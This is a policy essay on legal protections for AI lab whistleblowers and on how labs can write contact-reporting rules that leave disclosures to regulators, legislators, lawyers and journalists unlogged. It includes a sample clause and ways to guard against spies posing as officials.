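The confidentiality condition is harder to meet with Congress than with a regulator, because committees often want to publish what they learn. An engineer who gives an aide a document on the understanding that the committee will keep it private meets the condition, but one who reads from it at a televised hearing almost certainly doesn't. An engineer would be sensible to get the aide's agreement in writing first.

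The immunity has other limits. It requires a suspected violation, so it doesn't cover an engineer who discloses a secret to warn of a lawful danger. It protects against trade-secret claims, but the employer can still dismiss the employee unless another law forbids it. A company might also sue for breach of a nondisclosure agreement, which is a contract claim, although a court could refuse to enforce the agreement against someone who reported lawbreaking. The section also doesn't excuse someone who broke into files.

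Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer the employee to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. The access agreement in the SL5 security draft would need this notice, since it includes a nondisclosure agreement. A lab that put its contact-reporting rule in the same agreement would thus also have to tell staff that they could give secrets to officials in confidence. A company that omits the notice loses only the right to recover extra damages or legal fees if it sues that employee under the federal trade-secret law.

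### *Tides v. Boeing*

Boeing fired two auditors under a policy that closely resembled a rule requiring employees to report contact with journalists. Matthew Neumann and Nicholas Tides joined the company in January 2007 and helped test the controls on its financial computer systems. From February they told managers about what they saw as pressure to approve weak controls, and about outside contractors who both designed and audited the controls.

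In April a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* left messages for the two Boeing auditors, Tides and Neumann. Boeing's policy required staff to refer media inquiries "of any kind" to its communications department and to get that department's review before releasing company information. Neither auditor replied at first, because they hoped to settle the matter internally. In late May the reporter came to Neumann's home, and he spoke to her. Neumann later sent her the text of a manager's email reminding the auditors that they needed approval to release information to the media. Tides forwarded internal emails and documents to her in July, after a poor performance review.

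The newspaper published its article on 17 July. Boeing had already begun monitoring the two men's computers and email, and it dismissed both that autumn. In the dismissal letters, Boeing said they had disclosed information without approval and had failed to refer the reporter to the communications department.

The auditors sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, arguing that a newspaper article may eventually "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator. In *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (Silverman, 2011), the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, rejected this reading as "boundless" because almost any disclosure could eventually reach an official, which would make the list of protected recipients meaningless.

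Silverman contrasted the Sarbanes-Oxley section with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees and protects "any disclosure" of certain wrongdoing unless the law specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. Courts have applied that act to leaks to the press. The court reasoned that Congress knew how to protect such leaks and chose not to for company employees. The Senate committee that wrote the section described it as protecting reports to people with the authority to act on them.

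The ruling is convincing as a reading of the text, but a post on the Whistleblowers Blog, *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* (2011), objected that the judges ignored the same court's earlier discrimination cases. Those cases weighed the employee's interests against the employer's, and one of them protected a press conference. The judges declined to decide whether a separate part of § 1514A, on assisting legal proceedings, might cover some media contact, so that narrow argument remains available in a future case.

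The auditors had first complained to their managers, as many companies ask, and their complaints were about the subject the law was meant to address. Once they had spoken to the reporter, Boeing had a ground for dismissing them that didn't depend on those complaints. A listed AI lab in California with a rule on media contacts would have the same ground for dismissing an engineer who spoke to a reporter, even if the engineer handed over no documents.

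The National Labor Relations Act is one exception. It protects most non-managerial employees when they act together over pay and working conditions, which can include going to the press. It would help engineers protesting their own treatment far more than engineers warning that a model is unsafe for the public.

### Public disclosure in Europe and Britain

Article 15 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects disclosures to the press or the public under certain conditions. Ordinarily, the employee must first report to an authority, whether or not they have already reported internally. They can go public if nobody takes appropriate action within the time allowed, which is generally three months, though an authority sometimes has six.

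An employee can go public straight away if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

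Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. If an engineer in a lab's Paris office learned that the company had hid such an incident, told the AI Office in September, and saw no action by the following spring, the engineer could then take the story to a newspaper and be legally protected. Someone in San Francisco with the same evidence could not rely on the directive, because it works through the national laws of EU countries and American law would normally govern a dismissal in California.

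The directive protects reports of breaches of EU rules, so it gives little protection to reports of a danger that no EU rule addresses. But it requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder reporting. A duty to tell the employer about a call to the AI Office could well count as hindering. A duty to tell the employer about a call to a journalist is less likely to count, because the directive treats public disclosure as separate from reporting.

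Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers disclosures about dangers as well as legal breaches. A worker can disclose information that they reasonably believe shows a danger to anyone's health or safety, if they also reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. Members of Parliament are among the approved recipients. To go to the press, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must usually have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for an exceptionally serious failure.

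Section 43J of the same act makes any agreement void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. A prior-approval clause would fall within this wording if it covered conversations with an MP or a regulator. As under California's SB 53, it is harder to say whether a notice clause precludes disclosure, because a worker who must report a conversation can still have it.

### DeepMind's lifelong limits on criticism

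A staff dispute at Google DeepMind shows how much a void clause can still matter. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that many employees of the London-based lab had signed non-disparagement agreements that continue to apply after they leave. Dozens joined a discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). One employee told the newspaper that leaks and criticism from staff are often "the only way that people find out about the harms".

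Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and didn't plan to enforce the agreements after people left. It has begun omitting the clause from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. An anonymous employee said that if the clause can't be enforced, the reason for it "is to basically intimidate people".

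Google's reply, even if sincere, leaves existing staff worse off than OpenAI left its former staff in 2024. OpenAI told most of them in writing that it released them. A plan not to enforce a clause can change with the company's management, and Google's reported assurance concerned people who have left, which doesn't help current employees. Removing the clause from new contracts suggests that the company can manage without it.

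Section 43J would override the clause only when an employee makes a protected disclosure. The clause could not stop a researcher in London from telling a reporter that a particular model had helped testers plan an attack, provided the researcher met the conditions for going to the press. But it might still apply if the researcher said that Google cared more about revenue than about safety, because that might be an opinion with no protected information in it. Few people could judge the difference before speaking, so the clause can deter a lot of lawful speech even if no one enforces it.

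If DeepMind had also required employees to report contact with journalists, those who spoke anonymously to the *Washington Post* would have had to tell the company about the interviews or break the rule.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In a statement published by Senator Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that AI employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public, and that the bill would let them speak up without fear of retaliation.

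The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, regardless of the size of the company or its models. It would cover the salesperson who fell outside SB 53's protection for reporting dangers, as well as a freelance tester paid by a lab. It probably wouldn't cover an evaluator whose organisation takes no money from the lab.

Three kinds of information qualify:

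- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system;
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The third kind would make the most difference, because it doesn't depend on lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't read it as requiring a catastrophe. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is far higher. Under the third kind, however, the employee reports the company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. An engineer who wrote to a senator the day after finding a fault might have to explain why they already believed the company would do nothing.

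Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes good faith as enough for protection, without proof that anyone broke the law. The bill is a little stricter, because it also requires the employee's belief to be reasonable.

Protected recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member or committee of Congress, and supervisors or colleagues who can deal with the problem. Sarbanes-Oxley refers to "Federal" agencies, but the bill omits that word, so California's Attorney General should qualify. The table applies the three American laws to the test contacts, assuming each law covers the subject matter.

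| The engineer talks to | Sarbanes-Oxley (retaliation) | Section 1833(b) (trade-secret claims) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (retaliation, if passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawyer at the SEC | Yes | Yes, in confidence | Yes |
| The California Attorney General's office | No | Yes, in confidence | Yes |
| An aide to a Senate committee | Yes | Probably, in confidence | Yes |
| A reporter | No | No | No |
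| An outside evaluator | No | No | No |

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department, and can move to federal court, with a jury, if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation that covers legal costs. The bill allows up to six years to bring the court case, but the complaint to the department follows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which sets a 90-day deadline. An employee who relied on the six-year limit could miss that deadline and lose the right to sue.

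In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment added contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. As of early December 2026, neither version appears to have become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

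### Would the bill stop a notice clause?

The bill bans retaliation but, unlike Rule 21F-17, does not ban impeding a report. A lab could therefore require staff to log every contact with Congress, and nobody could challenge the rule itself under the bill's main prohibition. The Labor Department handles complaints from individuals who have suffered retaliation. The bill would not give it the power to penalise a company for a policy, which the SEC did with Guggenheim.

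Under the bill, no contract, "policy form" or condition of employment may waive or alter the rights it provides. An employee might use this ban to challenge a notice clause, arguing that the clause alters the right to talk to Congress by attaching a condition to it. The weakness of this argument is that the bill creates no general right to talk to Congress, only a right not to suffer retaliation for doing so, which an engineer who logs the call keeps in full.

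The engineer would have a stronger position after being fired, because a lab that fired someone for not logging a call to a senator would have to meet the same demanding standard of proof as under SB 53. But this protection would apply only after a dismissal, so it would not help colleagues who read the rule and decided not to call.

AIWI wants the bill to forbid employers from "impeding, restricting, or discouraging" protected activity, in a provision modeled on the SEC's rule. The word "discouraging" would go further than that rule and would defeat Commissioner Peirce's argument in the Activision case. AIWI also wants courts to be able to order relief early in a case, once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. The first change matters more for contact reporting and would add only one sentence to the bill.

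### Other federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections. In July 2026, House members introduced some of its other ideas separately as the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Two other proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three was law.

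Coverage of these proposals has concentrated on what companies and regulators would have to do. It is much less clear whether any of the proposals would protect an employee who speaks up. Such protection is needed because an audit depends on the information the auditor gets, and an engineer who knows that a transparency report is false takes a risk by telling anyone.

The SAFE AI draft could change the position of outside evaluators because, according to Transformer, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An engineer who told one of them about a hidden incident would be talking to a federal official, and existing laws, including California's, already protect many disclosures to officials. Telling METR about the same incident would remain unprotected. A lab whose contact-reporting rule covered all government officials would have to decide whether staff must log conversations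 with the evaluators working inside the company.

### Jacob Coxon's warning

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity to warn the public about AI. He wrote on X that the people building it "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

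Coxon needed little protection from whistleblower law, because he had already left and his warning was an opinion about the whole industry. It revealed no trade secret and accused nobody of breaking a particular rule. The law would also have offered him little protection. European law covers disclosures about breaches and British law covers disclosures about dangers or wrongdoing, but a belief that AI may kill everyone is probably too general for either. His colleagues could speak openly because their employer tolerated it, but it may not tolerate an employee describing a specific failed test.

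A general warning also persuades fewer people. One senior House Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. Coxon might have answered that criticism with specific evidence, but disclosing it would have carried far greater legal risk.

He was next due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. The hearing was also to include representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Menin has sponsored a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay after reported violations.

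Most of the laws in this area don't protect disclosures to a city council. Sarbanes-Oxley and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act cover disclosures to Congress but not to other legislatures. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to local officials only if they are confidential, which excludes public testimony. Section 740 of New York's labour law is broader. It protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and its list of public bodies includes Congress, state legislatures, elected local bodies and their staff. A New York employee who wanted to go to the council, as Coxon did, but without resigning first would therefore have protection.

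Section 740 generally requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to raise the problem with a supervisor before taking it to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger or likely destruction of evidence. Unlike a notice clause, this rule requires the employee to tell the company about the danger, so that it can act, but not about the conversation with the council.

### Should the law protect contact with the press?

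The best reason for protecting press contact is that official channels can fail. OpenAI began releasing former staff from their exit agreements within days of a news report, while the 2024 complaint to the SEC has had no known result. An agency may lack authority over a danger that breaks no law. It may also have reasons not to act, especially as the government relies more on the same companies for its own AI. In Congress, a member of the minority party can write to a company, but the company can ignore the letters.

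Protection might also improve the information that reaches the public. Employees who want to keep their jobs now usually speak to reporters anonymously, and readers can't judge how much an anonymous source knows. If the law protected people who went public after trying other routes, more of them could give their names and answer questions.

One argument against protecting disclosures to the press is that publication can't be undone. A regulator can investigate a secret training method and keep it secret, but once a newspaper prints it, competitors can use it and the company loses the trade secret. Reporters have no duty to keep the technology secret, even if they promise to protect the source's identity.

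The danger is greater when the secret bears on national security. The first kind of information listed in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a flaw that could let someone steal an advanced model. Publishing such a flaw is especially dangerous because thieves could learn of it before the company had fixed it. Under the U.S. Code, a person who passes on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, can face up to 15 years in prison. An intelligence officer could also pose as a journalist, so a security team has a legitimate interest in knowing who is approaching the company's researchers.

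These objections apply mainly to technical detail. The public can learn that a company hid an incident, or skipped a test it had promised to run, without learning how the model works. The law for federal employees already makes a similar distinction to some extent, since it protects disclosures to the press but excludes classified information. AI companies have no equivalent of the classification system, and they should not decide alone what counts as secret. But Congress could exclude a short list of material from protection, such as model weights, unpatched security flaws and instructions for building weapons.

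AIWI proposes protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the European rule, and it would answer most of the security objection if it excluded the most dangerous material. But employees would have to judge for themselves whether a channel had failed, and one who judged wrongly could lose both their job and their legal protection. A fixed period like the EU's three months reduces that uncertainty, but an engineer who fears an imminent disaster can't wait that long.

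## Drafting a contact-reporting rule that leaves whistleblowing intact

A lab can protect its staff without waiting for new laws by writing its contact-reporting rule so that whistleblowers never appear in the contact log. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on raising concerns, and some of the wording would suit such a rule.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, before any other frontier lab had made its whistleblowing policy public (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI replaced this policy with a 13-page version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

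| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside recipients | Agencies that enforce laws, such as the SEC | The same, with Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline named |
| Telling OpenAI about an outside report | Not mentioned | Not required "in advance" |
| Anonymous internal reports | Allowed | Allowed; OpenAI says it can't access data that would identify the sender |
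| Searching for an anonymous reporter | Forbidden | Not mentioned |

The new version of OpenAI's policy helps an engineer who wants to call a Senate aide, because it names Congress. But it exempts staff only from giving notice "in advance", so OpenAI could separately require them to log outside contacts within a week and argue that the two policies were consistent. The wording KBR adopted for its SEC settlement also covered notice afterwards, and OpenAI could do the same by adding "or afterwards".

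The revision also dropped a useful sentence from the 2024 policy that barred staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who used the company's anonymous Integrity Line. The technical safeguard described in the 2026 version makes it harder to trace a message, but a manager could still guess who wrote it from the contents, or compare it with a contact log. In an appendix for EU staff, OpenAI goes further and promises not to share a reporter's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, beyond authorised personnel without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires it. A contact log could easily contain such information. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that staff elsewhere can't tell whether they have the same protection. AIWI nonetheless considers the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier lab, and found that it at least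 partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations.

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, published in December 2025, covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Other misconduct fell under policies that Anthropic had not published at the time. AIWI's summary doesn't mention disclosure of outside contacts or attempts to identify whistleblowers.

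In *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether they protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose "full", while xAI said it protected only reports to a regulator. OpenAI's answer seems to overstate its protections, because its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies and it said elsewhere in the survey that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures. Anthropic said its agreements had no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

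OpenAI links its policy to security in two ways. When announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that staff may raise concerns but may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, and cited the technology's importance to US national security. The policy also lets the security team lead misconduct investigations. Its examples of misconduct include media leaks, unauthorised communication channels and undisclosed relationships, with no exception for contacts the law protects. The policy's section on outside reporting should protect an engineer who messages a state investigator on Signal, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by repeating that protection beside the examples.

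A company's actions also have to match its written rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Which contacts to report

A contact-reporting rule should depend mainly on what the outsider does. Warning signs might include asking for restricted technical information, offering money for an easy "consulting" job, or hiding who they work for. Staff would report a friendly stranger from a conference who starts asking about model weights, but wouldn't have to log every conversation with a foreign friend.

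Requiring employees to report anyone who asks for restricted information isn't enough on its own, because reporters and investigators often ask for it too. An employee would have to report an SEC lawyer who wanted the results of an unpublished safety test. The rule therefore also needs a list of exempt contacts.

The exemption should depend on who the contact is and apply whatever they discuss, so that an employee doesn't have to make a legal judgement before every call. It should also remove the duty to give notice before or after the contact, since either notice identifies the employee.

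Regulators, legislators and their staff belong on the list of exempt contacts. Foreign regulators are harder to cover, since exempting every foreign official would defeat the purpose of the rule. A lab could name the foreign regulators its staff might reasonably need to contact, such as the EU's AI Office and British financial regulators.

No US law requires a private company to exempt contact with journalists from its reporting rule, but there is a practical case for doing so. A notice requirement does little to stop an employee determined to leak, who won't report the contact. It mostly produces a list of employees who followed the rule and spoke to reporters about harmless subjects. The company can still forbid staff to give reporters trade secrets, because exempting a conversation from the reporting rule doesn't authorize any disclosure made in it.

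The rule needs a separate exemption for contact with lawyers. An engineer who has to log a meeting with a well-known whistleblower lawyer reveals almost as much as one who logs a call to the SEC. AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern even inside the company, so a rule without this exemption could expose people who haven't yet decided to report anything. Staff can't rely on the company's own lawyers for this advice, because those lawyers have to act in the company's interests.

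### Who holds the reports, and for how long

In most companies, contact reports would go to the security department, which would share them with HR and managers when it saw a problem. At OpenAI, misconduct investigators discuss their findings with HR and then agree on any discipline with the appropriate manager. That process is normal for theft or harassment, but it would show contact reports to the people most able to retaliate.

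An outside firm could hold the reports instead. Its staff would need counterintelligence experience so that they could advise employees and recognise when several employees had reported the same name. The contract should let the board's audit committee, rather than executives, hire and dismiss the firm, and should require the firm to tell the committee if anyone asked for names improperly. At Barclays, the chief executive was able to ask the bank's security department to find the author of a letter. An outside firm could still give in to the lab that pays it, but an executive would have to persuade it to break its contract.

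The rule should also bar anyone from using the reports to find the source of a disclosure to an exempt contact. This ban is hard to apply because investigators may not know at first whether they are looking for a whistleblower or a spy. Suppose a newspaper describes an unreleased model's training method. The custodian should refuse to search the reports, although the company can still check who opened the relevant files. If evidence later shows that a foreign intelligence service had the same files before the article appeared, the custodian could search for reports about that service and release only those.

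A short retention period limits the damage if the company later breaks its promises. Security staff will object that intelligence services can take years to recruit someone, so an old report may still matter. The custodian can meet most of this objection by deleting the employee's name after a year but keeping the outsider's details. If the same outsider approaches another employee three years later, the custodian will recognise them without knowing whom they approached first. Deletion also means that a foreign service that steals the log will learn less about which of its approaches failed. A lawsuit or government investigation may require the company to keep some records longer.

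Employees should get a copy of anything they report, because someone dismissed as suddenly as Korbak would have no access to the company's records.

Finally, the company should not discipline anyone for leaving out an exempt contact. This protection fails if a manager can demand to know who an unexplained call was with. The employee could instead explain the call to the custodian, who would tell the company only whether the contact was exempt. If the list of exemptions is long, that answer wouldn't reveal whistleblowing, because the call might have been to a divorce lawyer.

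### A sample clause

The following wording is an illustration. A lab would need to adapt it to the laws that apply to its staff.

> (1) If you have access to unreleased models, you must tell the Contact Officer within five working days when someone outside the company asks you for restricted technical information, offers you money or favours for information, or appears to work for a foreign intelligence service. (2) You do not have to report, before or after it happens, any contact with a US federal, state or local government body, a legislator or their staff, a foreign regulator on the attached list, a lawyer, a journalist, or an evaluator the company has engaged. This applies whatever you discuss, and even if you reasonably but wrongly believe that the person is one of these. (3) If you learn that the person is an impostor or works for a foreign intelligence service, you must report the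 approach, but you do not have to say whether you replied. (4) The Contact Officer works for an outside firm and will not give your name to managers, HR or company lawyers. The officer may give it to named security investigators only on specific evidence of foreign spying or theft of model weights. Nobody may use a report to look for the source of a disclosure to anyone listed in clause 2. (5) The Contact Officer will delete your name after 12 months, unless a spying investigation or the law requires the officer to keep it. You may keep a copy of your report. (6) Nobody may discipline you for not reporting an exempt contact, or ask you whether you had one. (7) This rule overrides any other company policy or agreement on reporting contacts. It does not change what information you may share.

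Paragraph 7 addresses the problem at Guggenheim Securities, where one document protected whistleblowers and another contained the ban. The table compares the sample clause with a broad rule that requires staff to report every outside conversation about the company's work but adds that "nothing in this policy limits legally protected reporting".

| The engineer talks to | Sample clause | Broad rule with a general savings clause |
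|---|---|---|
| A lawyer at the SEC | No report | Unclear to the engineer; the SEC penalised Activision for a similar combination |
| The California Attorney General's office | No report | Unclear; depends on the subject and on whether a duty to give notice "prevents" disclosure |
| An aide to a Senate committee | No report | Unclear; few laws protect the conversation unless it concerns fraud at a listed company |
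| A reporter | No report, but confidentiality rules still apply | Report required in most cases |
| An outside evaluator | No report if the company has engaged the evaluator; otherwise, only if the evaluator asks for restricted information or shows another warning sign | Report required |

The engineer can check the list in the sample clause to see whether the contact must be reported. Under the broad rule, the engineer would need a lawyer to interpret the savings clause, and might have to report that conversation.

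Evaluators are the least certain case. A lab can bind the evaluators it works with to secrecy, which makes exempting them less risky. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from pre-release testing are covered by nondisclosure agreements or need OpenAI's approval for publication. But the sample clause doesn't specify which documents an engineer could show an evaluator, so a lab would also need written approvals like those that might have helped Korbak.

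### A spy posing as a journalist or regulator

Suppose a foreign agent emails an engineer, claims to be an SEC lawyer, and asks for files about a safety incident. If the rule fully exempts contact with regulators, the engineer wouldn't have to tell anyone. The agent could isolate the engineer by explaining, truthfully, that the company has no right to know about contact with the SEC. But if the rule required staff to report every approach from someone claiming to be a regulator, it would also expose engineers who talk to real regulators.

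The danger of impostors is smaller when the employee initiates contact. An engineer who calls the number on the SEC's website has very probably reached the SEC. Impostors mostly rely on approaching people first, so the extra checks can focus on contacts that outsiders initiate.

The simplest check is to call back. The engineer ends the conversation, finds the agency's main number independently, and calls to ask whether the lawyer works there. The engineer should use a personal phone, since the company may be able to see calls on its own devices, and doesn't have to give a name. The same method works for a congressional committee, and for a reporter whose newspaper lists staff contact details. It works badly for a freelancer, and it can't expose a spy who really does work for a news organisation or who runs a real newsletter as cover.

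A lab should teach this check but not make it a condition of the exemption. If it were a condition, an engineer who spoke to a genuine investigator without calling back would break the rule, and one who did call back might have to reveal the contact to prove it. Under paragraph 3 of the sample clause, an engineer has to report the contact only after learning that the caller was an impostor.

This method works better when the agent approaches more people. Suppose the fake SEC lawyer writes to ten engineers and each independently has a 30% chance of checking with the agency. The probability that at least one of them discovers the fraud is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and the security team can then warn the others. If the agent approaches only one engineer, the probability is just 30%. The 30% is invented, but with any similar figure, the method is much less likely to expose a patient agent with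 a single target than a broad campaign.

An independent lawyer can help an employee who is the only one targeted. The lawyer can contact the agency without naming the client, confirm the caller's identity, and pass on documents safely. A lab could pay for a few hours of this advice through a fund that keeps users' identities hidden from the lab. Most employment lawyers aren't trained to recognise spies, but they would probably notice if an "investigator" refused to deal with them. AIWI's Third Opinion service also lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This would help an engineer decide whether a concern was serious, but it wouldn't verify a caller's identity.

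Staff who are suspicious of an approach but can't confirm anything could report it voluntarily, without giving their own name or saying whether they replied. The report might contain only the caller's name, number and request. If the caller had approached dozens of employees, this would reveal little about any one of them. But if the caller was a real journalist working with one source, the company would learn that a story was coming and might guess who was helping. These voluntary reports should therefore also go to the outside custodian, who can check the caller before warning anyone at the company.

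### Objections from security officers

Spies can use a list of exemptions to choose a cover identity, as some security officers will point out, and training can only partly solve this. But a spy can also pose as a journalist or regulator under a broad rule, and an engineer who thinks they are secretly helping the SEC is unlikely to log the contact just because the rule requires it. A broad rule would mainly add reports from people who had no reason to hide the approach, and they can still report it voluntarily under a rule with exemptions.

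Another objection is that staff often notice warning signs too late, as O'Neill's account of slow recruitment suggests. A lab could also require the few people who can copy model weights to report close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals, much as the government does for clearance holders. The exemptions should still apply to them. Requiring this of the whole company would produce far more reports about employees who have nothing worth stealing.

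Labs also worry about losing trade secrets, but access limits and monitoring of file transfers protect those more directly than a log of employees' contacts, whoever the recipient is. Keeping the route to officials open also matters for safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. If managers chose not to disclose such a result, officials might hear of it only from an employee.

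### Objections from whistleblower advocates

Advocates can argue that no log is safe, because a company that writes good limits can also remove them. OpenAI removed the ban on looking for anonymous reporters from its policy after 15 months, although nothing suggests that it did so in order to search for anyone. AIWI adds that internal policies usually don't create rights an employee can enforce in court. A lab could address much of this by putting the limits in employment contracts and promising that any change would apply only to future reports, but few companies may want to go that far. When AIWI asked AI companies only to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

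Advocates also have reason to think that anonymity matters more than it used to. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. That was more than all the named cases AIWI had documented over nearly a decade. Because AIWI chose the cases, they don't measure how common anonymous disclosure is, but they show that many insiders won't speak under their own names. AIWI also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. Around 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had done so too, so the 95% figure partly reflects how common internal reporting is. It is still consistent with employers retaliating against people they can identify.

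Even a narrow log may frighten staff who don't trust the company to respect its limits. After the October firings, Wang warned colleagues in a post quoted by Forlini: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". An exemption in paragraph 2 won't reassure staff who believe this.

A lab that its employees don't trust would do better to make reporting voluntary for most of them, and compulsory only for those who can copy model weights or change critical security systems. It could no longer discipline other staff for concealing a suspicious contact, but it could still advise them and collect warnings about spies. Employees are also more likely to report contacts if they aren't afraid of the contact log.
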